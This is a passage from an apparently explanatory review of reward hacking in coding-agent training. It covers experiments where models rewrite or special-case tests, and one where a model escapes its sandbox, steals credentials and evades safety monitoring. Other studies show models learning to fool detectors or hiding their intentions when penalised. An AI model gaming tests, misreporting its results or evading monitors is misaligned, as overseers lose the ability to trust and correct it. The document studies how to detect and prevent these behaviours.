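Part of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. In Kouremetis's audit, the agents passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved 26.1% honestly. The cheated passes make up 37.1% of all passes but about 15% of all attempts. Differences in models, tasks, internet access and detection methods could explain the remaining gap.

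Manually reading a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare behaviour, as NIST also warns. O4-mini overfitted the tests in about 1% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, so a reviewer who read 50 random transcripts of those attempts would have had roughly a 60% chance of finding no cases. The UK AI Security Institute manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, which is safer but takes far more work.

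A language model can read every session, but its errors affect the measured rate. Transluce's judge was a Claude model, and the SWE-chat results that Transluce broke down by model all came from Claude agents. If related models tend to excuse the same shortcuts, the judge would miss some cases. The second opinion from GPT-5.6 Sol could catch severe verdicts that were wrong, but not cases the judge never flagged. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to check the whole session to confirm that something is missing.

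Transluce got the idea for its study from Ryan Greenblatt's account of overselling in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt often gives agents tasks that are very difficult or whose results are hard to check, and lets them run for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects this to make misbehaviour more common and more visible than in typical use.

Developers also choose which incidents to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of models acting deceptively, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). A rising count could reflect worse behaviour, better monitoring or greater openness, so a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither.

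## Training experiments with faulty tests

Incident reports show that agents cheat, but they rarely show whether training with faulty rewards caused the cheating. To find out, researchers have to choose the tests and train a model on them. Several groups have done this since late 2025, and their results seem to conflict. In some runs, models that were rewarded for false passes produced about as many false passes at the end of training as at the start. In others, a model that had hardly ever cheated ended up cheating on almost every task.

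### Honest mistakes that three tests miss

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The original suite has about three tests per problem, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more. Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. The main model was a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek and Llama models of similar size. Each condition had five runs of 400 training steps.

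A false pass in this experiment is a program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones. Zhang found no sign of tampering or special-casing among them. They looked like honest attempts with a mistake that three tests missed. In the main model, false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. On 292 problems held out from training, the copy trained on the added tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points.

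The flat share is surprising because in about 12% of the main model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass, so only wrong code received positive advantage. But the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from each model, and the share of false passes in these samples predicted quite well which problems would later reward false passes (a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model). Zhang concludes that training selected among errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

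The added tests are imperfect too. Zhang checked all 2,821 of the main model's rewarded false passes and confirmed that the code was wrong in 48% of them. The rest failed the added tests for other reasons, such as a test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input. The confirmed errors alone still showed no growth.

A longer run might have turned out differently, so Zhang trained new copies of the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps. The false passes again did not grow. This is good evidence for DeepSeek, but a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The models were also tiny by current standards and wrote single functions, so the result is weak evidence about large agents that work through a repository for hours.

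### Exploits that a model seldom tries

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to induce cheating. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty grader. The easiest exploit is to insert a certain string as a comment. One of the hardest works on a grader that calculates the expected output from the same input it passes to the submitted program. The program can replace that input with one that has a known answer.

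The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty grader's reward and a secure grader's reward grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the programs that produced this gap were honest attempts with bugs, like those in Zhang's experiment. The group gives no step counts for these runs.

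A second experiment suggests that the choice of model mattered. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models to imitate 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13 types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open-weight OpenAI model) both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen could evidently cheat but seldom tried unless told to, so reinforcement learning had few exploits to reward.

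### Shortcuts that work on every task

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a task with a much simpler exploit. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives a problem file and a test file, and can rewrite both. It earns the reward if its own version of the test returns True, so it can change the test to accept anything or change the target to a number it can reach. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the answer solves the original problem.

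The team trained eight models with five passes over 4,000 problems. Six never learned to cheat and instead got better at the arithmetic. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the 3B model ended up doing so on about 60% of problems.

The results changed when the team first fine-tuned the models on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning. The team kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer and the filter checked only the test result. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but most of the larger ones started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, reached a cheating rate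 of 96.3%.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with that model, cheating stayed near zero. With fewer than 200 such examples included, the model had cheated almost all the time. Llama 3.1 8B was less susceptible, and its cheating stayed near zero even with the examples included.

The training also made the models special-case tests more often on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. A language model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests had special-cased them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after both stages. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, so the second stage caused most of the increase, at least for this model. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact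 rates are uncertain. The training had rewarded rewriting the test, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers into their code, so they had learned something broader than the specific behavior that was rewarded.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) produced cheating without planting examples of it. Their tasks list some trains and the direction each one travels, and the model must find a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. One grader only checks that the rule gives the right direction for every train listed, so a model can pass by special-casing, writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. A stricter grader renames the trains before checking, which makes these lists fail but doesn't affect general rules.

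The team trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps, one with the lenient grader and one with the strict grader. In the lenient-grader run, the rewards from both graders rose together until about step 250. After that, the lenient reward kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the strict-grader run, the gap stayed near zero. The team ran each version only once, and the tasks were logic puzzles, but the two runs differed only in the grader. A 200-step experiment would have missed the effect. Someone who saw only the lenient reward would have seen steady progress, which fits the proof by Moya and colleagues that one can't detect false passes from a training record alone.

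A comparison of two released models also suggests that longer training is a cause. On 1,000 of these tasks, Helff and colleagues found no cases of Olmo-3 32B listing the answers and 13 cases of Olmo-3.1 32B doing so. Olmo-3.1 32B had the same kind of reinforcement learning for longer.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Anthropic has run the largest experiments of this kind. MacDiarmid and colleagues published the first in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. The Anthropic team told a model about certain hacks, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on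 coding tasks from the company's real training environments, where the hacks worked.

The model learned to use the hacks and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later study that found the same effect, reports that such models reason about undesirable goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight. Khalifa and colleagues report that Anthropic's models also sabotaged safety-related code.

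The British team trained four open models, two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS, on programming-contest problems where three hacks were possible. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway under most training settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

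The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. In one run, Olmo 7B failed 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. In a second run with the same setup, it failed 39% of the time. Its overall misconduct scores in the two runs were 12.8% and 10.0%, respectively. Golechha and colleagues also trained a version in environments where the hacks didn't work, and it too drifted slightly towards misconduct, so some of the change came from the rest of the training.

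Anthropic's second experiment, from August 2026, used a far more capable model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model a plausible picture of what their normal training might produce without their efforts to prevent and detect hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. It appeared well behaved in evaluations with no obvious grader and no reward for misconduct.

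The model Qi and colleagues started from never carried out unauthorised attacks, which makes reward hacking a plausible cause, as they tentatively conclude. However, a comparison with the starting model can't separate the effect of faulty graders from that of a long run of reinforcement learning in general. This distinction matters because there was drift in the British team's control runs.

The models' attempts to get around monitoring are the most relevant result for coding agents because they resemble the disabled checks in Transluce's real sessions. They suggest that rewarding an agent for gaming tests could also make it more willing to switch off a check that no test covers. These experiments did not measure whether the models' ordinary code became more vulnerable.

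### Why some flaws grow and others don't

The experiments differ in models, tasks and training length, any of which could explain the conflicting results. They also differ in how widely each flaw can be used.

| Experiment | Flaw in the tests | Where the flaw works | False passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Too few tests | Different mistakes on different problems | Flat, at about 15% of rewarded programs |
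| EleutherAI | 26 planted exploits | Only problems with that exploit | Very slow growth |
| Khalifa and colleagues | The model can edit the test | Every problem | None in six of eight models; up to 96% after fine-tuning on some cheats |
| Helff and colleagues | The grader accepts a list of answers | Every problem | Growth after about step 250 |

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this difference in a model small enough for them to calculate everything exactly. It has about 100,000 parameters and answers 64 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and one particular wrong number. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number but kept the total number of accepted errors fixed.

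Before training, an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. After 400 steps, the average was 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong number and 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. The ten runs with the shared number ranged from 2% to 56%, and half of them ended below the starting level. The pattern was clearer with GRPO, where false passes fell by about 10 percentage points when the errors were all different and rose by 66 when they were all the same.

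The explanation is that a model uses the same weights for every task. When training makes an answer more likely on one problem, it also tends to make that answer more likely on others. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on all problems, a share u of the problems accept it, and the model's overall pass rate is V. Where the grader accepts the answer, it scores 1 − V above average. Where the grader rejects it, it scores V below average. Adding these up gives the net push from all the problems together:

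```text
u × (1 − V)  −  (1 − u) × V   =   u − V
```

At a pass rate of 40%, training reinforces an error that the tests accept on 90% of problems and suppresses one that they accept on 2%. An error that they accept on half the problems becomes more common at first, then less common once the pass rate exceeds 50%. The formula does not include the number of errors the tests let through. The formula is only a rough guide, because it ignores other influences of about the same size and assumes that the model makes the error equally often on every problem.

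To check that shared weights were responsible, the team gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems that shared an error then made no difference. The team also compared two repairs to the grader, each of which stopped it from accepting the same number of errors. At the higher of two learning rates, removing the error that all problems shared left the model 38 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones. At the lower rate, the difference was 8 points. A developer who can repair only some of the tests should therefore start with those that accept mistakes the model makes on many tasks.

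Li, Pandey and Chen offer this as a possible explanation for the conflict between earlier studies, but they have not tested it on language models. The explanation fits the table fairly well. Most of Zhang's false passes were mistakes specific to one problem, while rewriting the test or listing the answers works on every problem. If EleutherAI's 26 exploits were evenly distributed, each would have worked on only about 4% of problems.

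Two results fit this account less well. Zhang's false passes should have become rarer, but they stayed level, and six of the eight Countdown models never learned a hack that worked on every problem. The number of tasks a flaw affects can matter only if the model sometimes exploits the flaw, and most of these models started doing so because their fine-tuning data included examples of cheating. The safest reading is that false passes become more common when a model already produces them occasionally and the same trick works on many tasks.

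### The missing test for vulnerabilities

Insecure patterns resemble the flaws in both groups of experiments. The joined query from the order search looks like one of Zhang's false passes, an honest attempt with a flaw that the tests miss. But it will also pass functional tests for almost any database search whose test inputs contain no apostrophes, which would make it one of the flaws that training reinforces across tasks.

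The safe query, however, works just as widely. In the multiplication experiment, the correct answer mostly differed from problem to problem, so only the wrong answer could be reinforced by all of them. With database queries, both versions would be reinforced, so the multiplication results don't indicate which one the model would come to favor. The calculations by Rad and colleagues and by Moya and colleagues suggest it would be whichever version the model wrote more often at the start.

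No published experiment appears to have trained a model on functional tests alone and measured how often its working code is vulnerable before and after, which would be the direct way to settle this. The closest experiments include security in the reward. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained two Qwen models with six rewards, all of which included a security score. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that combines test results with a penalty for warnings from a static analyser, and *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) relies on a model that detects vulnerabilities. Such experiments can show whether a security reward helps, but not how training on functional tests alone affects security.

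The biggest gap in the case against test-based rewards is the lack of an experiment measuring how training on tests affects the rate of vulnerabilities. Training could have raised that rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Zhang's design would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with only functional tests and the other with security tests as well, and compare both with the starting model. SusVibes-style tasks would work well because the vulnerable version of each feature is known to pass the functional tests. Researchers would have to measure what share of the working solutions are secure, since training also changes how many solutions work.

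Researchers should also break down the results by type of weakness. In Veracode's tests, models usually avoid SQL injection but seldom avoid log injection. If training on functional tests alone favours whichever version of the code, safe or unsafe, is already more common, it would make SQL injection rarer and log injection more common. An average over all weaknesses could hide both changes.

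## Training experiments that penalize cheating

Several groups have added a detector to a setup in which a model learns to cheat, then measured what happens when the detector's verdicts change the training. They used small open models and short programming problems, so the cheating was easier to find than in a long agent session. The results depend on the quality of the detector and on what the training program does when the detector flags cheating.

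### Responses to a detector

A trainer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward of a flagged attempt, or an amount proportional to the detector's score if the detector returns a score instead of a yes or no. The trainer can also drop the flagged attempt, so that it affects neither the group's average nor the weights, or alter the attempt's advantage, for example by scaling down the reward used to calculate it.

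Suppose a passing attempt earns 1 and a failing one 0. Of eight attempts at a task, two pass honestly, four fail honestly and two pass by cheating. One cheat is blatant and scores 0.9 on the detector, the other is disguised and scores 0.3, and every honest attempt scores 0.1. The detector flags anything above 0.5. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Response | Blatant cheat | Disguised cheat | Honest pass | Honest failure |
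|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Subtract 0.5 if flagged | +0.13 | +1.21 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
| Subtract 2 if flagged | −1.89 | +1.13 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| Subtract twice the score | −1.61 | +0.66 | +1.42 | −0.47 |
| Drop if flagged | no update | +1.15 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| Scale the reward by relative score | −1.71 | −0.47 | +1.53 | −0.22 |

Subtracting 0.5 from the blatant cheat's reward leaves it just above the group's average, so training still reinforces the cheat slightly. Subtracting 2 makes the cheat the lowest-scoring attempt in the group. Dropping the attempt neither reinforces nor discourages it.

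The main objection to penalizing cheating that a detector flags is that an imperfect detector misses some of it. The penalty discourages the cheating that the detector catches, but disguised cheating still earns the same reward as an honest pass. The same is true of any other training response that depends on the flag.

The rule in the last row comes from *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) and compares each score with the group's average. It catches the disguised cheat because its score of 0.3 is above the average of 0.225, but an honest pass with a score of 0.3 would have received the same negative advantage. Wu and Tang change the reward before the program calculates the group's average, which is why the honest passes rise from +1.00 to +1.53. If they had changed only the cheats' advantages afterwards, the honest passes would have stayed at +1.00.

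### Penalizing compared with dropping

Wong, Engels and Nanda had compared penalties with dropping in experiments that preceded *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, with 16 attempts per problem. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting half a point. A function called `run_tests` checked each solution, but the model could overwrite it by defining its own function with that name.

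Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. When trained without a detector, it found the loophole in every run, after roughly 80 to 100 steps, and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems.

The team first used a perfect detector, which ran the real tests to see whether a solution had passed only its own tests. A penalty of 3 points kept cheating at about 0%, and dropping the flagged attempts kept it at 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, so suppressing cheating need not reduce coding ability.

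Cheating rose gradually when detected cheats were dropped from training, because some attempts both solved the problem correctly and overwrote the test function. The detector did not count these as cheating, so training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution. The penalty discouraged overwriting whenever it appeared in a real cheat.

To imitate weaker detectors, the team randomly flipped some of the perfect detector's verdicts, reducing its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Penalties still suppressed cheating better than dropping, but they reduced coding ability more. The team then tried two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model acting as a judge.

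The probe was about 80% accurate during training. Penalizing what it flagged kept cheating at 0% in all three runs, but when flagged outputs were dropped instead, cheating took over in one of three. The judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheats, but it raised so many false alarms that it was only about 50% accurate. Penalizing what the judge flagged still gave some protection, while dropping it failed in two of three runs, and both responses clearly reduced coding ability.

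Cheating rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and one with a penalty. At equal detector accuracy, dropping preserved about 2.3 points more coding performance (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The individual results are noisy because each condition had only three runs.

The team thinks that penalizing a flagged solution does more harm than dropping it because the penalty applies to the whole attempt. If the flag is a false alarm, the penalty makes every token of a good solution less likely, whereas dropping the solution only wastes it. They suggest that penalizing individual tokens might reduce the harm, but they did not test this.

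Dropping flagged attempts can backfire when the detector flags too many. In one run, dropping removed more than half of the attempts. Correct solutions were rare, so the few cheats the detector missed soon made up most of the remaining successful attempts, and cheating took over within a few training steps.

Accuracy alone did not reliably predict a detector's value. The probe, at 80% accuracy, did better than the artificial detector at 90%. With the artificial detector, cheating took over in one of three runs with a penalty. The team suggests that the probe may react to early signs of cheating.

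### How large a penalty has to be

The failed run with the 90% detector shows why the size of the penalty matters. A detected cheating attempt still earned the half point for formatting, and an undetected one earned the full 3.5. Cheating therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer, so it was still the model's best option whenever it couldn't solve a problem. The team calculates that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1.

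In general, cheating pays less than failing only if

```text
share of cheats caught × penalty  >  reward for passing − reward for failing
```

If the detector catches 90% of cheats and cheating gains 3 points, the penalty has to exceed 3.33 points to outweigh that gain on average. But a larger penalty also takes more points from honest solutions that the detector flags by mistake.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the penalty in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems for 120 steps, with eight attempts at one problem in each step. An attempt could contain up to three rounds of writing code and seeing the test result. The model couldn't edit the tests, but it could special-case them. Under a neutral prompt it cheated in only 0.9% of attempts, so the prompt used in training stated that printing the expected outputs counted as success. The results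 therefore show how penalties affect a model that has permission to cheat.

The detector returned a score between 0 and 1. The training program subtracted this score, times a fixed weight, from the reward, which was 1 for passing the visible tests. Some training problems had tests with a wrong expected value, so only code that cheated could pass. The table gives results for new problems with correct tests, averaged over steps 20 to 120 and up to 16 runs.

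| Weight of the penalty | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a weight of 0.5, the penalty had almost no effect, even though the detector recognised the cheats and gave them an average score of 0.88. After the penalty, a cheat kept 0.56 of its reward, while an honest failure ended up at about −0.08. Further training at this weight raised the share of cheats to about 95%. At a weight of 1, longer training eliminated cheating, but only after a long period in which the model cheated frequently. A weight of 2 kept the share of cheats at 2.4% when all the training problems had correct tests.

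Khalifa and colleagues reduced cheating in Countdown-Code with penalties that look too small. A cheat in that task has to change the test or the given numbers, so a simple file comparison can detect it. They subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a reward of 1, so a caught cheat always earned more than an honest failure. They used the Qwen2.5-7B model that had reached a cheating rate of 96% after learning from the small share of cheating examples. All three penalties brought the rate below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the share of problems the model really solved kept rising.

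The benefit carried over to other programming problems. As the penalty increased, special-casing fell from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. Prompts that forbade the model from changing the test suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did, but with the stricter of two wordings, the model also no longer solved any problems honestly.

Small penalties were probably enough because most of the other attempts succeeded honestly, which can give a cheat a negative advantage, just as secure solutions did for the insecure order search. Suppose five of eight attempts pass honestly, one cheats and two fail. With a penalty of 0.5, the cheat's reward is 0.5, below the average of 0.69. This model could learn the Countdown-Code task, and with the cheating examples removed it eventually solved about 78% of the problems. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments,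 about two thirds of attempts failed the visible tests even with a strong penalty, so the average was much lower and a cheat needed a much larger penalty to fall below it.

Other experiments support this explanation. Wu and Tang trained two small models on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole and saw the same sequence in both. At first, the models often rewrote the test function, but their own code failed the real checks they included. After about ten training steps, they tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with tests that could not fail.

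When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of them, did. Limiting how many correct solutions counted in each update made both models return to cheating sooner. Wong and colleagues also report that including easier problems can reduce cheating. A trainer can therefore discourage cheating by choosing tasks the model has a reasonable chance of solving, as well as by increasing the penalty.

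### Penalties based on internal representations

Wu and Tang looked for signs of cheating in the model's internal representations rather than in its finished code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, with one sentence in each pair about taking a shortcut and the other about doing the job properly. For 60 of the pairs, they subtracted the model's internal state after the sentence about doing the job properly from its state after the shortcut sentence. They averaged these differences to get a direction representing shortcuts, then scored each attempt by how far the model's state pointed in that direction.

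A randomly chosen cheat had a higher score than a randomly chosen other attempt 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance at telling the two apart. The paper describes reading the score at the last token of the prompt, but the model's state there is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the score must come from the model's response.

For attempts with an above-average score, Wu and Tang tried two ways of lowering the reward:

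```text
subtract:   new reward  =  reward − α × z
scale:      new reward  =  reward × (1 − α × S(z))
```

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The function S rises from one half at z = 0 towards one. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. The table shows how often each model cheated on test problems after 200 steps of training with α = 2. A dash marks a combination that Wu and Tang did not test.

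| Model | No penalty | Subtract | Scale | Penalty from a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% | 18.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% | 16.0% | – |

Scaling also preserved the most coding ability. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of LeetCode problems after training with scaling, compared with 1.2% after training without a penalty and 15.2% after training without the loophole. The figures have no error ranges, so scaling's advantage over the judge is uncertain.

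The rule about penalty size explains much of the difference between the two formulas. In these experiments, a successful cheat earned 3.5 points and a failure that compiled earned 0.5. If a cheat's score is one standard deviation above average, subtracting reduces it to 1.5 points, which is still more than a failure earns, while scaling reduces it to −1.6. With α = 1, scaling would reduce it only to 0.94 points, again more than a failure earns, and Phi-4-mini cheated 84.0% of the time at that setting.

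Because the score is relative, attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward even when every attempt in the group cheats. Training therefore favours the cheats that look least suspicious, which may be one reason cheating remained at 15% to 25%.

Jiang and colleagues' detector also uses internal states, but they trained it on labelled examples of cheating, and it doesn't need to compare a solution with the rest of the group. They repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-14B and a penalty weight of 10. Cheats fell from 95.9% to 4.0% of passing solutions, and honest passes rose from 3.8% to 37.6% of attempts. About 27% of attempts were honest and passed hidden tests, so most of the gain came from solutions that worked.

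The labels included failed attempts to cheat. When Jiang and colleagues labelled only successful cheats, most of the resulting detectors scored attempts to tamper with the tests lower than honest attempts at the same problem. NIST and METR had found many failed attempts to cheat in their evaluation logs, and a trainer would presumably want to discourage those too.

### Learning to avoid the detector

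The clearest case of evasion comes from a detector that Jiang and colleagues trained on the words in the code. At first it rated passing cheats as more suspicious than honest passes 96% of the time. After 240 training steps with this detector as the penalty, the figure was 14%. In the later part of training, cheats made up 46% of passing solutions, and the detector gave a low score to 339 of 344 of them. The model had largely stopped using the wording that the detector relied on.

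The detector based on internal states, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of those cheats. When Jiang and colleagues used the detector as the penalty in other runs, it stayed accurate for up to 360 steps. That is encouraging, but the runs were short, and a stronger model or one trained for longer might learn to evade it.

Another experiment based the penalty on simple features of the code, such as how many of the visible test's expected outputs appear in it as constants. Cheats made up only 1.2% of passing solutions between steps 140 and 240, because a program that prints memorised answers has to contain them in some form. The detector also compared syntax trees, but that comparison described changes to the test file, which the model couldn't make in these runs. The result therefore supports checking for copied answers but provides little evidence about comparing syntax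 trees.

In the earlier experiments by Wong's team, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during runs where cheating became dominant, and changed little in the others. In one run, the model's answers became much longer than in any other, and the judge was least accurate on long answers. The team did too few runs to establish that the model had learned to exploit this weakness.

The team's later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provides stronger evidence. Wong and colleagues found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate probes and judges by exploiting their systematic flaws. Detectors that passed more information into the training suppressed cheating better, but models evaded them more often, so a trainer can't simply choose the most informative detector. The lessons from coding also helped with detectors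 for medical chat and biography writing. An earlier version of the abstract reported that cheating in those two settings fell from 70–100% to 0%, but the later version says only that some of the methods returned it to its level before training.

As with faulty tests, a model can learn to exploit a detector's systematic errors but not its random ones. Results from the artificial detectors, which had some verdicts flipped at random, may therefore overstate how well real detectors with the same accuracy would work.

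Penalizing a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that the penalty led a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

### When honest code pays the penalty

A detector can also do harm by giving honest code a moderately high score. Jiang and colleagues compared their detector with a probe that reads the model's internal state after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. With a penalty weight of 10, both reduced cheating to a few percent of passing solutions or less. But late in the first 120 training steps, the truthfulness probe subtracted an average of 1.99 points from honest passing solutions, about twice what they earned for passing, while the authors' own detector subtracted 0.05.

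After longer training, at step 360, the models trained with the truthfulness probe passed honestly in only 2% of attempts and submitted an empty file in 90%. With the other detector, the figures were 22% and 21%. An empty file earned no reward, but it gave the detector no code to penalize, so it was safer than an honest solution. Both penalties would have looked successful if judged only by the cheating rate.

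The problem came largely from the probe's training data. The first labels missed many failed cheats, and with a probe trained on corrected labels, the honest pass rate was still 26% late in training. Penalizing only the part of the probe's score above one half also protected honest code, but about 5% of passing solutions were then cheats.

### One penalty for the whole attempt

Every response to cheating in these experiments applies to the whole attempt, so none tests whether a penalty works better when it falls only on the cheating lines. The attempts were also short (at most 1,800 tokens in Jiang and colleagues' experiments), so the penalties were spread over far fewer tokens than they would be in a long agent session.

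Jiang and colleagues' detector comes closest to locating a cheat. One version scores every token and averages the eight highest scores to rate the whole attempt. A trainer could in principle use the token scores to decide where to place the penalty. But the detector was trained on labels for whole attempts, so a high-scoring token isn't necessarily part of the cheat. Of the special-casing solutions that Jiang and colleagues held out for testing, 93% mentioned the shortcut in a comment. A penalty on the highest-scoring tokens might therefore fall on the comment and train the model to stop writing such comments, while leaving the line that returns the memorised answer unpenalised.

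## Training experiments that reward secure code

A vulnerability detector can contribute to the reward just as a detector for cheating can. The trainer scores each program on whether it works and whether it is secure, then combines the two scores. Researchers have tried this with static analysers, models that read code, security tests, and attacks on the running program.

### Security after training on tests alone

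In one of these projects, *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on short programming tasks. Their method, REAL, rewards both function and security, but for comparison they rewarded some copies only for passing functional tests. In this small version of the before-and-after experiment that seemed to be missing, the share of working programs that were secure fell in five of six comparisons.

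The table, calculated from the paper's pass rates, shows how many working programs were also secure. SafeSQL consists of database tasks where it is easy to write code vulnerable to SQL injection, and SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of weakness.

| Model size | SafeSQL, before | SafeSQL, after | SecCodePLT+, before | SecCodePLT+, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17 of 35 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 21 | 14 of 120 |
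| 3 billion | 23 of 51 | 5 of 73 | 18 of 46 | 34 of 126 |
| 7 billion | 50 of 55 | 3 of 74 | 18 of 49 | 47 of 128 |

The largest model's result on SafeSQL is surprising, because calculations by Rad and colleagues and by Moya and colleagues suggest that when safe and unsafe code earn the same reward, whichever is more common at the start should prevail. Instead, safe code fell from 91% of working programs to 4%. Yao and colleagues report the decline without explaining it. Perhaps joined queries were easier to get right, so attempts using them passed more often.

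REAL's own analyser produced the security counts, and it accepts false alarms by design so that it misses fewer problems. The paper reports one result per condition, with no error range. Even so, a fall from 50 of 55 to 3 of 74 is hard to dismiss. Training on tests alone can evidently make simple database code much less secure, though it doesn't always do so, since the same model's result on SecCodePLT+ stayed at 37%.

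### What each detector examines

*SecureCodeRL* uses Bandit, a public static analyser that looks for risky constructs in Python, such as the `eval` function, which runs text as code. REAL's analyser follows data through the program. It marks user input as a source and a database call as a sink, and flags the program if a path connects them without a safeguard. In the unsafe order search, such a path runs from the customer's label to `db.execute`.

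SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, uses a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities. On average across four benchmarks, this model flagged 81% of vulnerable code, but 41% of its warnings were false alarms. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse overall. The detector is given the CWE type to look for, which improves its accuracy. The type is known in training because each task was written to elicit a particular weakness, but an ordinary feature request has no such label.

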